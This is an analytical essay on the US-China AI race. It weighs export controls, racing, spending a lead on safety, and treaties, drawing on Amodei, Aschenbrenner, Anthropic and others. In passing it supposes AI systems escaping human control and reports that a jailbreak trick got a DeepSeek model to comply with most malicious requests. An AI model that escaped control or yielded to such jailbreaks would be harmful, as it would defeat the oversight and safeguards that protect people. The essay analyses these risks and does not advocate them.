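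The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thought the May 2025 hearing had made China look far more competitive than it was, and compared that impression to the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, and the US built more of its own, though it had been ahead all along. The comparison is a fair warning that alarming estimates can be useful to those who want to build. But Chinese models really have stayed within about a year of American ones, so the concern about China has a basis that the missile gap lacked.

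### Cutting China off or selling to it

According to Chow, the arrival of K3 left Washington with three questions: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models in the US, and how to get other countries to adopt American AI. American companies could develop AI at full speed whatever the answers. The questions are about what China and everyone else should be able to get from the US, and people who agree that the lead is short have reached opposite conclusions about this.

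McGuire favors denying China American chips. In his July 2026 interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, he said K3 showed that China was "not falling further behind" and was using every available means to stay about six to eight months behind. Several of those means came from the US. The White House had said that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data it had taken from American models by distillation. K3 is also too large to run on an ordinary computer, and almost all the cloud chips that can run it come from US companies.

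Because of this dependence, McGuire wanted the US to cut off Chinese developers' access to computing power. He doubted that the US could fully stop distillation, but distillation replaces only part of the training process. Developers still need computing power for the rest and to serve their customers, so without it they would get much less use out of whatever they had copied. He also thought distillation endangered American investment, because companies can't justify spending billions on a model that a rival can partly copy for almost nothing. Before the May summit, he had argued that the only way to change Beijing's mind about AI safety was to combine a narrow dialogue with the toughest possible export controls.

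Jensen Huang of Nvidia draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. In Taipei in May 2025, he called the export controls a failure, saying they had given Chinese chipmakers the motive and the government support to develop faster. Sacks made a related argument that July when he defended the decision to let Nvidia sell a less capable chip in China. He argued that if Nvidia stayed away, Huawei would have the whole Chinese market to itself and could use the income to compete abroad.

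Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, told the senators much the same thing. She said controls might slow an adversary down, but people would still advance with what they had. If America's partners could not get American technology, they would adopt alternatives, even if these were less advanced for now. Su had a large stake in the matter, since AMD expected the latest restrictions to cost it $1.5 billion in revenue (PBS, *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman testifies on AI competition in Senate hearing*). She still wanted "appropriate controls" on what allies could buy, according to Tiber Creek Group (2025), a lobbying firm that summarized the hearing.

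Huang and McGuire disagree about China, but the two camps agree about most of the rest of the world. OpenAI wanted to sell American AI to any country willing to use it on democratic terms, while keeping strict chip controls on China and perhaps adding to them. In the Action Plan, the White House called it an "unforced error" not to meet allies' demand for American chips and models. It also proposed checking the location of advanced chips, to catch diversions to China, and restricting more of the parts that go into chipmaking machines. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) saw a marked change from the Biden administration, which had relied mainly on restriction. The change was largely in policy toward countries other than China.

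They also have different leads in mind. McGuire wants to protect the gap between the two countries' best models, while Huang and Sacks give more weight to how much of the world runs on American technology. Selling chips to China would probably spread American technology but narrow the gap between models, because Chinese developers would have more compute to train with. Which lead matters more depends on where the gains from being first come from. If progress is about to compound, the next few years will decide the outcome, and it makes sense to deny China chips now even if Huawei is stronger in ten years. If the gains come from locking in customers, the contest could last for decades, and giving Huawei a protected home market looks like the larger mistake.

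Huang's conclusion that the controls failed doesn't follow from the short lead. They may have failed, or they may have kept the lag at seven months when it would otherwise have shrunk to two. Telling which requires an estimate of where Chinese models would be without the controls, and the present lag doesn't provide one. The White House's account of K3 doesn't settle the question either. If Moonshot had to go to Thailand for its chips, the controls didn't stop it from getting them, but they may have made the chips harder and more expensive to get.

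### Whether speed lengthens the lead

Similarly, a short lead doesn't by itself show that the US should speed up. Speeding up helps only if China doesn't speed up too, and a follower that learns from the leader may speed up automatically.

An invented example makes the difference plain. Suppose American and Chinese models each gain one point a month on some scale, and China is seven points, and therefore seven months, behind. Then the Americans change their pace. China may keep gaining a point a month through its own efforts, or it may simply copy whatever the Americans had seven months earlier. Fourteen months after the change, the lag would be:

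| American pace | China keeps its own pace | China copies after seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 10.5 months | 7 months |
| Stays the same | 7 months | 7 months |
| Halves | None | 7 months |

The racing argument is right if China keeps its own pace, because speeding up would then lengthen the US lead, and halving the American pace would eliminate it in just over a year. If China instead advances by copying the US, it stays seven months behind whatever the US does, although a slower pace would put the US fewer points ahead.

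At first sight, the record looks more like copying. McGuire's estimate of July 2026 is close to the one Kai-Fu Lee gave in September 2024. In between, American companies developed AI about as fast as they could, and for most of that time their government wanted them to go even faster. This did not clearly lengthen the lag.

Supporters of racing can reply that the lead would have vanished without the effort, because China was speeding up as well. In the example, if China had doubled its pace while America stayed at one point a month, China would have drawn level in seven months. If both had doubled their pace, America would still have been seven points ahead, but the lag would have fallen to three and a half months, because China would have needed half as long to gain seven points. For the lag to stay at seven months while both sides double their pace, the American lead has to grow from seven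 points to 14. So racing may have increased the American advantage in ability even if the lag in months stayed the same.

The reply works only to the extent that China's acceleration didn't depend on American progress. If Chinese developers sped up because American companies kept giving them better models to learn from, a US slowdown would have slowed China too. The evidence points to a mixture of independent progress and reliance on the US. K3 depended on American technology, according to McGuire, while DeepSeek worked out R1's training method itself. A steady lag is consistent with any such mixture, so it can't show how much of the lead the US would lose by slowing down.

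The lag also takes months to reflect a change in pace. If the US doubled its pace and China did not, the lag would stay at seven months for the first seven months, because China would take that long to reach the level at which the US sped up. If the US sped up in the spring of 2026, the lag might therefore not show it until the end of the year. The wide US margin on the Artificial Analysis index in December could be an early sign of such an acceleration, though the harder tests account for part of the margin.

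If copying is important, racing also gives China dangerous abilities sooner, a drawback that supporters of racing seldom mention. When China follows at a fixed distance, an ability that American companies develop a month earlier also reaches China a month earlier. If the Chinese model is open-weight, anyone with enough hardware gets the ability then too. Being first does have the real benefit that American models can be tested early. In the Action Plan, the White House argued for such testing because the dangers in American frontier models were probably a preview of what adversaries would soon have.

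The argument also depends on how much a policy would slow American development. If the lead is six months and China keeps its own pace whatever America does, which is the assumption most favorable to racing, halving the American pace would use up the lead in a year. A safety rule that delayed American development by two weeks a year would take 13 years to do so. A rule that only delayed the release of finished models, while work on the next ones continued, might not shorten the lead in development at all. The argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause by America alone than against the testing and reporting rules it has more often been used to oppose. Using it against those rules requires an estimate of how many months each would delay American development, which OpenAI did not give for any of the 781 bills it counted.

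## The argument for a longer lead that leaves time for safety

A country two years ahead can hold back a new model for six months and still be in front, but a country two months ahead can't. Some of the people most worried about the dangers of AI therefore want the American lead to be longer. They agree with supporters of racing that China must not get ahead, but they want to use part of the lead to make AI safe.

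The argument has changed along with the estimates. In 2023, when most people thought the US was years ahead, supporters argued that it could regulate AI without fearing that China would catch up. Since early 2025, the argument's best-known supporter, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, has said that the US must first gain time for safety, mostly by holding China back.

### Room to regulate, 2023

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate to regulate AI but warned that rules could slow American companies and let China move faster. A month later, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) called such fears "overblown" in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*. Chinese researchers had told them that China's language models were at least two or three years behind, so American lawmakers could regulate from a position of strength.

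The three had other reasons besides the estimate. Chinese developers mostly reproduced and adjusted foreign research, so they would probably slow down if leading foreign developers did. They also depended on American hardware. Of the Chinese models whose chips the three had identified, 17 used Nvidia's and only three used Chinese ones. And Beijing's rules were already stricter than anything Washington had proposed. Since January 2023, providers had been responsible for "rumors" in their models' output, and a draft rule would have required them to verify that their training data was true.

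The estimate has not held up well. On Epoch AI's scale, Chinese models have trailed by at most 14 months since 2023. But the slipstream argument doesn't depend on the estimate. If China slows when America slows, regulation shortens the lead only slightly, however short it is. Toner, Xiao and Ding also asked for something fairly modest, a law to enforce the main principles of risk frameworks the federal government had already written.

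In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of such rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He assumed that America had ten times as much compute as China, which he took to be a lead of one to two years. Training the next generation of models would cost a large company at least $25 billion, and testing a model for dangerous abilities might cost $25 million, or about 0.1 percent of that. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would raise the figure to about 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for the next round of rules. By his estimate, the combined 2 percent would leave America able to train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times.

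By Alexander's own conversion of compute into time, that shortens the US lead by three to six days. He compared this with a proposal to sell China advanced chips. He said the sales could cut the US compute advantage to about two to one, and he thought anyone afraid of losing to China should worry about them first.

His calculation works for rules whose main cost is money. A rule that makes a company wait two months before starting its next training run sets the company back about two months, whatever the testing costs. The 2023 argument therefore applies better to testing and disclosure than to a deliberate slowdown, which is what the later versions are about.

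### Two months or two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling very advanced AI until the company fired him in April 2024. That year he published a long essay series on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He expected companies to reach it soon after AI could do AI research, through a burst of progress he called an intelligence explosion.

"The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, argues that the US might have to pause at the most dangerous moment, perhaps "delaying by 6 months", to check that it could still control its systems. With a two-month lead, the country would have no time for this and would race on. With a two-year lead, it could "cash in" part of that time to make the checks.

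Subtraction shows why he cared so much about the difference. The table assumes that American progress stops completely for six months and that China keeps its own pace:

| American lead before the pause | Position after the pause |
|---|---|
| 2 months | China is 4 months ahead |
| 7 months, the average since 2023 according to Epoch AI | US is 1 month ahead |
| 12 months | US is 6 months ahead |
| 24 months | US is 18 months ahead |

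The American lead, as Epoch has measured it, would barely be long enough for one such pause. It would allow a longer pause if China learns from American models, since China would then slow down too.

Much of what Aschenbrenner wanted would lengthen the lead without making any American model more capable. He thought that American training methods could soon give as much advantage as a computing cluster ten or even 100 times larger, but that security at American companies was so poor that China could steal the methods. Better security would keep that advantage.

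He dismissed a safety treaty between two closely matched rivals. He argued that arms control in the 1980s was stable because each side kept thousands of nuclear weapons and gained little by secretly building a few more. If a few months' lead in AI decides everything, a country that secretly breaks the agreement could win outright. He wanted the US to wait until it was clearly winning and then offer China a deal. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI. But he also expected the losing side to be strongly tempted to attack its rival's computing clusters before it was too late, so China would have the most reason to attack just when it also had the most reason to accept the deal.

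*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to him, argues that stories like his help bring about the dangerous world they describe. His own reasoning gives this some support. He rejected a treaty because both governments would believe that a few months' lead was decisive, yet his essay tried to persuade one of them of that. He thought China would reach the same conclusion anyway once it saw AI companies' revenues and data centers grow, so American silence would gain nothing. Aschenbrenner later acquired a financial stake by founding an AI investment fund that managed over $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University.

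### Amodei on what DeepSeek had done

In late January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that limiting China's supply of chips now mattered more. Many investors and commentators believed that DeepSeek had matched American AI for a tiny fraction of the cost, and if they were right, the controls looked pointless. Amodei argued that DeepSeek had done roughly what anyone following the industry's costs should have expected.

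He began with scaling laws, the pattern that models get steadily better as developers spend more on training. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of some important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Better methods also keep lowering the cost of reaching each level of performance. In 2020 his team had estimated that improved algorithms cut the cost by a factor of about 1.7 a year. In 2025 he guessed that the factor was about four.

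He then applied this to DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model. Anthropic had trained a comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nine to 12 months before he wrote, for what he called "a few $10M's". At the usual rate of cost decline, an equally good model should have cost a third or a quarter as much most of a year later. V3 was weaker than Sonnet, and he generously put the difference at a factor of two in training cost. He therefore considered it perfectly normal for V3 to cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet. DeepSeek had reported $5.6 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, which is only one reading of "a few", V3 was between five and six times cheaper, slightly less than the trend predicted.

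From the same comparison, Amodei concluded that DeepSeek had come close to American models "7-10 months older" for much less money. He measured that lag between the models' training dates. By release date it is about six months, since Anthropic released Sonnet in June 2024 and DeepSeek released V3 in December. He also said that Sonnet was still notably better on many tests, so China would take longer to truly match it. Readers had to take his word for Sonnet's cost and Anthropic's internal tests, and he was describing a competitor.

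R1 impressed him less than V3. Training models to reason was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies could reach OpenAI's level at once. He expected that to end as the leaders spent hundreds of millions or billions. Later estimates give this mixed support. CAISI put DeepSeek eight months behind in the spring of 2026, further back than R1 had seemed, but Kimi K3 was only about five months behind that summer.

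### One or two powers with advanced AI

Amodei argued that falling costs don't weaken the case for controlling chips, even though China would need fewer of them to reach any given level. When training becomes four times cheaper, he argued, AI companies spend as much as before, or more, and get a better model, so the country with more chips still comes out ahead. DeepSeek had shown that China had engineers good enough to use whatever chips it got, so Amodei thought the supply of chips would decide the contest.

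He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips, which American companies would have. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", with such AI in both countries, and China might take a commanding lead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", with the technology only in America and its allies, at least for a time. They might turn that temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI.

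Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success did not mean the controls had failed, because they were not designed to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000, worth around $1 billion, and trade of that size can be hidden. Millions of chips would cost $10 billion or $100 billion, which would be much harder to hide.

This was a reasonable argument about smuggling, but China had other ways to catch up. In an interview with ChinaTalk soon afterward, Amodei said he was less immediately concerned about Chinese companies renting American chips in foreign data centers, because the owners could cut them off at once. Fifteen months later, Anthropic was treating such rentals as one of the main gaps in the controls. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong post, objects that China could also steal the first such models almost immediately,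 ending the unipolar world as soon as it began. But the post also suggests that China might lack the chips to run the stolen models at a competitive scale.

### Spending the lead

The essay on DeepSeek was about national power and had little to do with AI safety. Amodei connected export controls to safety in the ChinaTalk interview, when Jordan Schneider asked how someone who had long warned about racing could favor them.

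Amodei called the claim that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct", but he also thought that America had to protect itself against the AI it was building. He proposed creating a lead and using part of it for safety. If the lead were two years, he said, "Maybe we can spend six months of those two years" making sure that American systems were safe.

A country can create such a margin by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei expected to need some of both, but pointed out that speeding up leaves less time to be careful, whereas export controls widen the gap without using up that time. This is his main answer to the objection that pursuing a longer lead is just another form of racing. The answer is sound within limits, because if controls delay a Chinese model by six months, American companies gain that time without having to skip any tests.

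The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* presents the two methods as parts of one policy, in which Washington helps American companies toward human-level AI while slowing China down. This is closer to what the US has done since 2022, restricting chip exports to China while American companies built as fast as they could. The controls make it possible to avoid racing, but the companies can still race while the controls are in place.

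Amodei argued that one law could make Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all do the same safety work, so none would lose to the others by doing it, but that nothing comparable exists between the US and China. He thought treaties might make things "10% safer" and were worth having, but that neither country would stop without far stronger evidence of danger than anyone had yet produced. He also said the plan "may be futile".

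### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on May 14, turned the idea into a program. It estimated that American models led by "at least several months" and said that quick action might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. It then described two versions of that year.

| | The US acts | The US does not act |
|---|---|---|
| Lead in models | 12 to 24 months and growing | A few months |
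| China's access to chips | Tighter controls and better enforcement | Smuggling, foreign data centers and looser export rules |
| A breakthrough released in the US in 2028 | China matches it in 2029 or 2030 | China follows within months |
| Who sets the rules for AI | Democracies | Authoritarian governments have much more influence |

The failure in the right-hand column involves a lead of a few months, like the one America has now. Anthropic warned that a lead this short would be dangerous once AI was much more powerful.

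To avoid it, Anthropic wanted the US government to crack down on chip smuggling and Chinese use of data centers abroad, and to close gaps in the rules on chipmaking equipment. It also asked for a law making clear that distilling American models without permission is illegal, help for companies to detect it, and a push to sell American AI to the rest of the world.

Anthropic did not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months, but it cited an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if the US tightened its controls. Alexander equates ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years, so 11 times would give almost exactly the lead Anthropic targeted.

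The same rate can also test Anthropic's claim that workarounds are what keep China close. Counting the workarounds, Jake Sullivan puts China's effective share of chips at nearly 40 percent, an American advantage of about 2.5 to one. This converts to a lead of about five to ten months, in line with most recent estimates. The match supports Anthropic's claim, though it may be luck. Dan Wang's estimate that the US has seven times China's compute converts to a lead of ten to 20 months, longer than most current estimates. So closing the loopholes could plausibly add months to the lead, but nobody has shown that it would add a year.

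Anthropic argued in the 2028 paper that in a close race companies would release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also said that Chinese developers took fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of the previous year, and CAISI had found that a version of R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. This is evidence that a Chinese lead would be worse for safety, but it doesn't show whether American companies would be more careful if their own lead were longer.

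Anthropic also wrote that the prospects for safety talks with China "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It thought a stronger America would have more influence and could offer Beijing more in return for cooperation. Aschenbrenner had argued much the same in 2024. The limited experience so far doesn't clearly support them. American officials tried to interest China in AI safety under President Biden, when many people still thought the US was years ahead, and Amodei himself told ChinaTalk that he understood there "wasn't that much interest from the Chinese side". Anthropic could reply that Beijing did not yet take advanced AI seriously, but in that case Beijing's view of AI, rather than the size of the US lead, determined its interest in talks.

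### How China has responded

The 2028 paper came out in the same month as President Trump's visit to China. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that Anthropic had advised tougher measures when it could have called for dialogue.

Amodei got a similar reception that September, when he proposed slowing AI development and again asked for restrictions on China. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the telecom analyst Xiang Ligang called the plan contradictory because it relied on China's eventual cooperation while trying to hold China back.

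Chinese state media would probably object to export controls whatever came with them, so their objections reveal less than a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who was writing for himself. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of the post. Liu expected AI to match him at his own specialty within a year, and regretted it. He kept working because he thought other companies would build the same models without him, leaving him "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also did not trust Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and wanted everyone to have open, cheap access to it.

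Anthropic's plan depends on its expectation that a large American lead would make China more willing to talk about safety. Liu instead regarded the prospect of such a lead as a reason to spread powerful AI more widely. He is one engineer and does not speak for Beijing, and he would have felt the pressure from other companies even without Anthropic.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he asked how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wanted, and why anyone should assume that the US would still control AI powerful enough to provide it. Amodei's answer to the second question is that the lead gives the US time to solve the control problem, which holds only if the US uses the time for that.

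### Who would spend it, and on what

Amodei proposed specific precautions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). Outside experts would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the others. The government could then block or reverse a release, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. He also proposed tighter chip controls and a coalition of democracies that would share chips with one another and deny them to rivals.

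By September, Amodei (2026) wanted to go further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve so that work on the risks could keep up. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. Most people then put the American lead at around six months, whereas in 2025 he had imagined having two years to draw on. He proposed using the lead for safety work while also extending it. He claimed, in a passage that Global Times quoted, that the restrictions on China would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

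A slowdown immediately sets American companies back, while controls take longer to work because China keeps the chips it already has. If the US slowed down first, its lead could shrink for a year or two before it grew. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, who had just rejected the idea.

Anthropic would also gain from much of this program. Restrictions on Chinese chips and on distillation would weaken its cheapest competitors, and a campaign to export American AI would bring it customers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing is dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Slowdowns tend to favor the leader. But Amodei's testing plan would let the government block Anthropic's own models, and he had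 argued for export controls as early as January 2025, when the company was smaller. His commercial interest is a good reason to check figures that only Anthropic can supply, such as the cost of Sonnet, but the case for a lead that leaves time for safety doesn't depend on them.

Sullivan's remarks at Harvard that October suggest how the plan could go wrong even if it lengthened the lead. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said that "perhaps the most important race" was to avoid a race to the bottom, in which each side is so set on winning that neither takes steps on safety. Senator Ted Cruz had argued that if there must be killer robots, they should be American, but Sullivan said he saw no difference between American and Chinese ones. He also thought that a concrete plan with guardrails could help speed innovation because Americans had grown so skeptical of AI, in which case some caution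 would not shorten the lead.

None of the measures in Anthropic's 2028 paper would require an American company to use the extra months for safety. That requirement is in Amodei's June proposal for testing, which Congress would also have to pass. Export controls already have support from people who simply want the US to win, many of whom oppose binding safety rules. If Congress passed only the controls, the US might get a longer lead without any plan to use it for safety.

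## The argument for coordination, from a lead or from near-parity

A country can use its lead in AI to bargain, even if it doesn't use the extra time for safety work. Some American officials have favored talks with China about AI because they think the US is ahead. Other people favor talks because they think the lead is nearly gone or could never be long enough to make racing safe.

Advocates of coordination want different kinds of agreement. A hotline for reporting accidents asks very little of each country, so the length of the lead hardly matters to it. A limit on training stronger models could make a country lose its place in the contest, so a difference of a few months in the lead might decide whether a government signs.

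### Talking because America is ahead

President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing on May 14, 2026. On the sidelines, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices for AI to keep the most powerful models from "nonstate actors". He said the two sides could have "wholesome discussions" "because we are in the lead", and he did not think they would be having the same talks if China were "this far ahead of us", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026).

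Bessent gave no figure for the lead. A few weeks earlier, CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the US frontier. The American lead was also easy to see because Anthropic's Mythos had just exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, which prompted banks to rush repairs to their systems.

He also didn't explain why a lead should make talks possible, and journalists understood him in two ways. CNBC wrote that the lead allows the US to talk. Lawder, who covered the same interview for Reuters, wrote that the lead was the reason Beijing was interested. Both interpretations are plausible, since a country that is well ahead can make concessions and stay ahead, and a country that is behind has reason to find out what its rival can do.

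The two governments had already held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must always control nuclear weapons. Public estimates of the American lead fell sharply over those months, so neither government seems to have needed a lead of a particular size before talking. This doesn't quite test Bessent's claim, because America was ahead the whole time by Epoch AI's measurements.

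If the lead gives the US leverage, access to chips is the obvious thing to trade. During the summit, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's second most powerful chip, the H200. Bessent said he knew nothing of the approvals and that the Commerce Department made such decisions, which suggests that he, at least, did not ask for anything on safety in return.

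A country in the lead may also see no need to bargain. Bessent said the US would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and "roll those out to the world", which sounds more like setting a standard than negotiating one. On September 8 he ruled out slowing down: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, quotes this remark but still urges him to discuss the pace of development with China. The lead had made Bessent willing to discuss access to the models, but not how fast companies should build them.

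Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find a similar weakness in Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan to pull ahead first and offer China a deal afterward. The plan assumes that China would let the US reach superintelligence without going to war to prevent it, and that Washington could then impose its terms without unbearable losses. It also assumes that an American government with that much power would still want safety rules. They doubt that it would, because the Trump administration has talked of dominance and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

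The country in the lead has selfish reasons to talk. Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) that former officials expect safety talks to show Washington where Beijing is advancing and where it is vulnerable. Critics of the Biden-era talks complained that China had used them in much the same way.

### When neither side can win safely

The argument from near-parity is that being first justifies a large risk only if a country can get far enough ahead to benefit. If its rival is a few months behind, the rival will soon have the same abilities. Hurried work also endangers both countries, because an AI system that escapes human control could do damage anywhere. If both countries accepted a binding limit, each would therefore give up an advantage that it probably couldn't have kept.

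Kimi K3 seemed to confirm that the race was that close. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead, which now looked as if it might have collapsed. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap at "roughly two to three months" and disputed that the winner takes everything. The most popular model in Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. This is good evidence that programmers switch models easily, but it doesn't tell us much about whether a military advantage would last.

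If the argument for a treaty rests on near-parity, it weakens every time the US pulls ahead, which can happen with the next model release. Newer American models had passed K3 by September.

The more careful arguments for restraint don't depend on how many months ahead the US is. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, questions whether China is racing at all. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that neither country has imposed secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race, and that China does not talk, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further and describes the real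 race as one among mostly American companies.

If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the US could slow down without letting another country win, whatever the size of its lead. The risk would be that American talk of a race persuades China to start racing. His argument is stronger about Beijing than about Chinese companies. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher, felt forced into an arms race by other companies, not by Beijing. Even if Beijing isn't racing, it could have trouble persuading Chinese companies to stop.

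### Restraint by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base their case for restraint on how easily rivals could sabotage each other's AI projects. They expect that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and will act before a rival wins. Schmidt had said a few months earlier that the American lead was gone.

A country could begin by spying on its rival's AI project, then have an insider tamper with the training data. If that failed, it could launch a cyberattack on a data center's power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb the building. Putting data centers underground would take several extra years and push the cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. Since each side can do this to the other, neither can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. *Superintelligence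 Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a longer American lead would endanger the United States by giving China more reason to sabotage American projects. If so, the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants might be harder to hold than the present one. They still support export controls, but they don't think a voluntary halt would work, because militaries want the abilities it would forbid and neither side could check that the other had stopped. They think the threat of sabotage would give each government the leverage to demand inspections.

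Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat would be credible. Superintelligence still sounds like science fiction to most officials, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over what looks like harmless research. They think an attack would be much more likely if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. By then, though, an agreement on pace would have little time to work.

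### How much a cheat could gain

Aschenbrenner objected to a treaty between close rivals on the grounds that a few months of secret work could win the contest. The table shows when he would be right, assuming both countries agree to stop improving their models but one secretly continues at its old pace. It gives the months of undetected work the cheating country would need to gain a decisive lead, for several guesses at how long a lead must be to be decisive.

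| Decisive lead | American lead at the start | Secret work the US needs | Secret work China needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | 1 month | 5 months |
| 12 months | 2 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 12 months | 7 months | 5 months | 19 months |
| 24 months | 2 months | 22 months | 26 months |

A close race does make cheating more rewarding for China, which has less ground to make up, but it makes cheating less rewarding for the US, which is further from a decisive lead. In the table, when the US lead shrinks from seven months to two, China has to gain five fewer months by cheating and the US has to gain five more. Beijing would have reason to worry about both countries' incentives, since a US with a long lead would need to gain only a little more to win.

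How large a lead must be to be decisive matters more than the starting gap. If a three-month lead were decisive, inspectors might have only a month to catch a violation. If it took a two-year lead, even slow and clumsy inspections could work. Leads of four to 14 months have not been decisive so far, which suggests that inspectors would have time to catch a violation. That would change if AI began to speed up its own development as much as supporters of racing expect.

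Anyone who actually cheated would also have to hide their data centers, which would slow them down. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* counts only about two dozen frontier companies across both countries, few enough for governments to monitor, but warns that monitoring will get harder as commercial networks spread. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware, at which point counting chips would no longer work as a check.

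NIPP, an American defense think tank, argues that Beijing likes the idea of AI arms control because it intends to cheat. If so, the US would need inspections whatever the size of its lead. The two governments would also have to agree on what they were giving up, which is hard when American estimates of how far a single Chinese model trails US models differ so widely.

### Terms a follower would refuse

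A limit that looks equal can favor the leading country. Suppose again that Chinese models are seven points behind on some scale and that each country gains a point a month. If both stop for a year, China is still seven points behind, but its lag in time has grown from seven months to 19, because American models reached its level 19 months earlier. If they instead agree not to go beyond today's best American model, China catches up in seven months.

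The country in front will prefer the freeze, and its rival the ceiling. When the two are only one point apart, the proposals differ much less. That makes fair terms easier to find, which is probably the best reason to think near-parity helps, though a close race may also make cheating more attractive to China.

Chinese commentators have noticed that a freeze would preserve the US lead. After Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua said American companies were trying to keep competitors from closing the gap. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he told Global Times, whose article Sputnik republished in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Amodei had also asked for tighter chip controls, which gave Ma some grounds for suspicion.

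Asia Times (2026) collected similar reactions in July. A Global Times commentary said Washington no longer expected to knock China out and was trying to hold on to its "window of advantage" for as long as possible. The columnist Chen Xia thought the US wanted global rules that would leave other countries permanently behind, and did not expect it to ease export controls in return. Fudan University researchers also see American chip policy as an effort to preserve dominance and keep China from catching up. Some of these reactions come from state media, but a country that is behind still has good reason to refuse a freeze that leaves the chip controls in place.

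Some of the same commentators reverse Bessent's explanation, saying Washington asked for talks because it fears China is gaining the advantage. Both accounts are hard to prove, but the disagreement may be useful because each government can tell its public that it is negotiating from strength.

A freeze might hurt China less than critics of the idea think. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June that the country's advantage "was never about building the largest model" and lay in its many factories and uses for AI. A limit on the most powerful models would leave Chinese companies free to install existing ones in those factories. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party also has reason to fear an accident, because an uncontrolled AI could threaten its rule, and that Beijing probably expects the danger to come from an American company rushing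 out a new model. If Beijing does expect that, a large American lead gives China more reason to want limits, as long as they bind the Americans.

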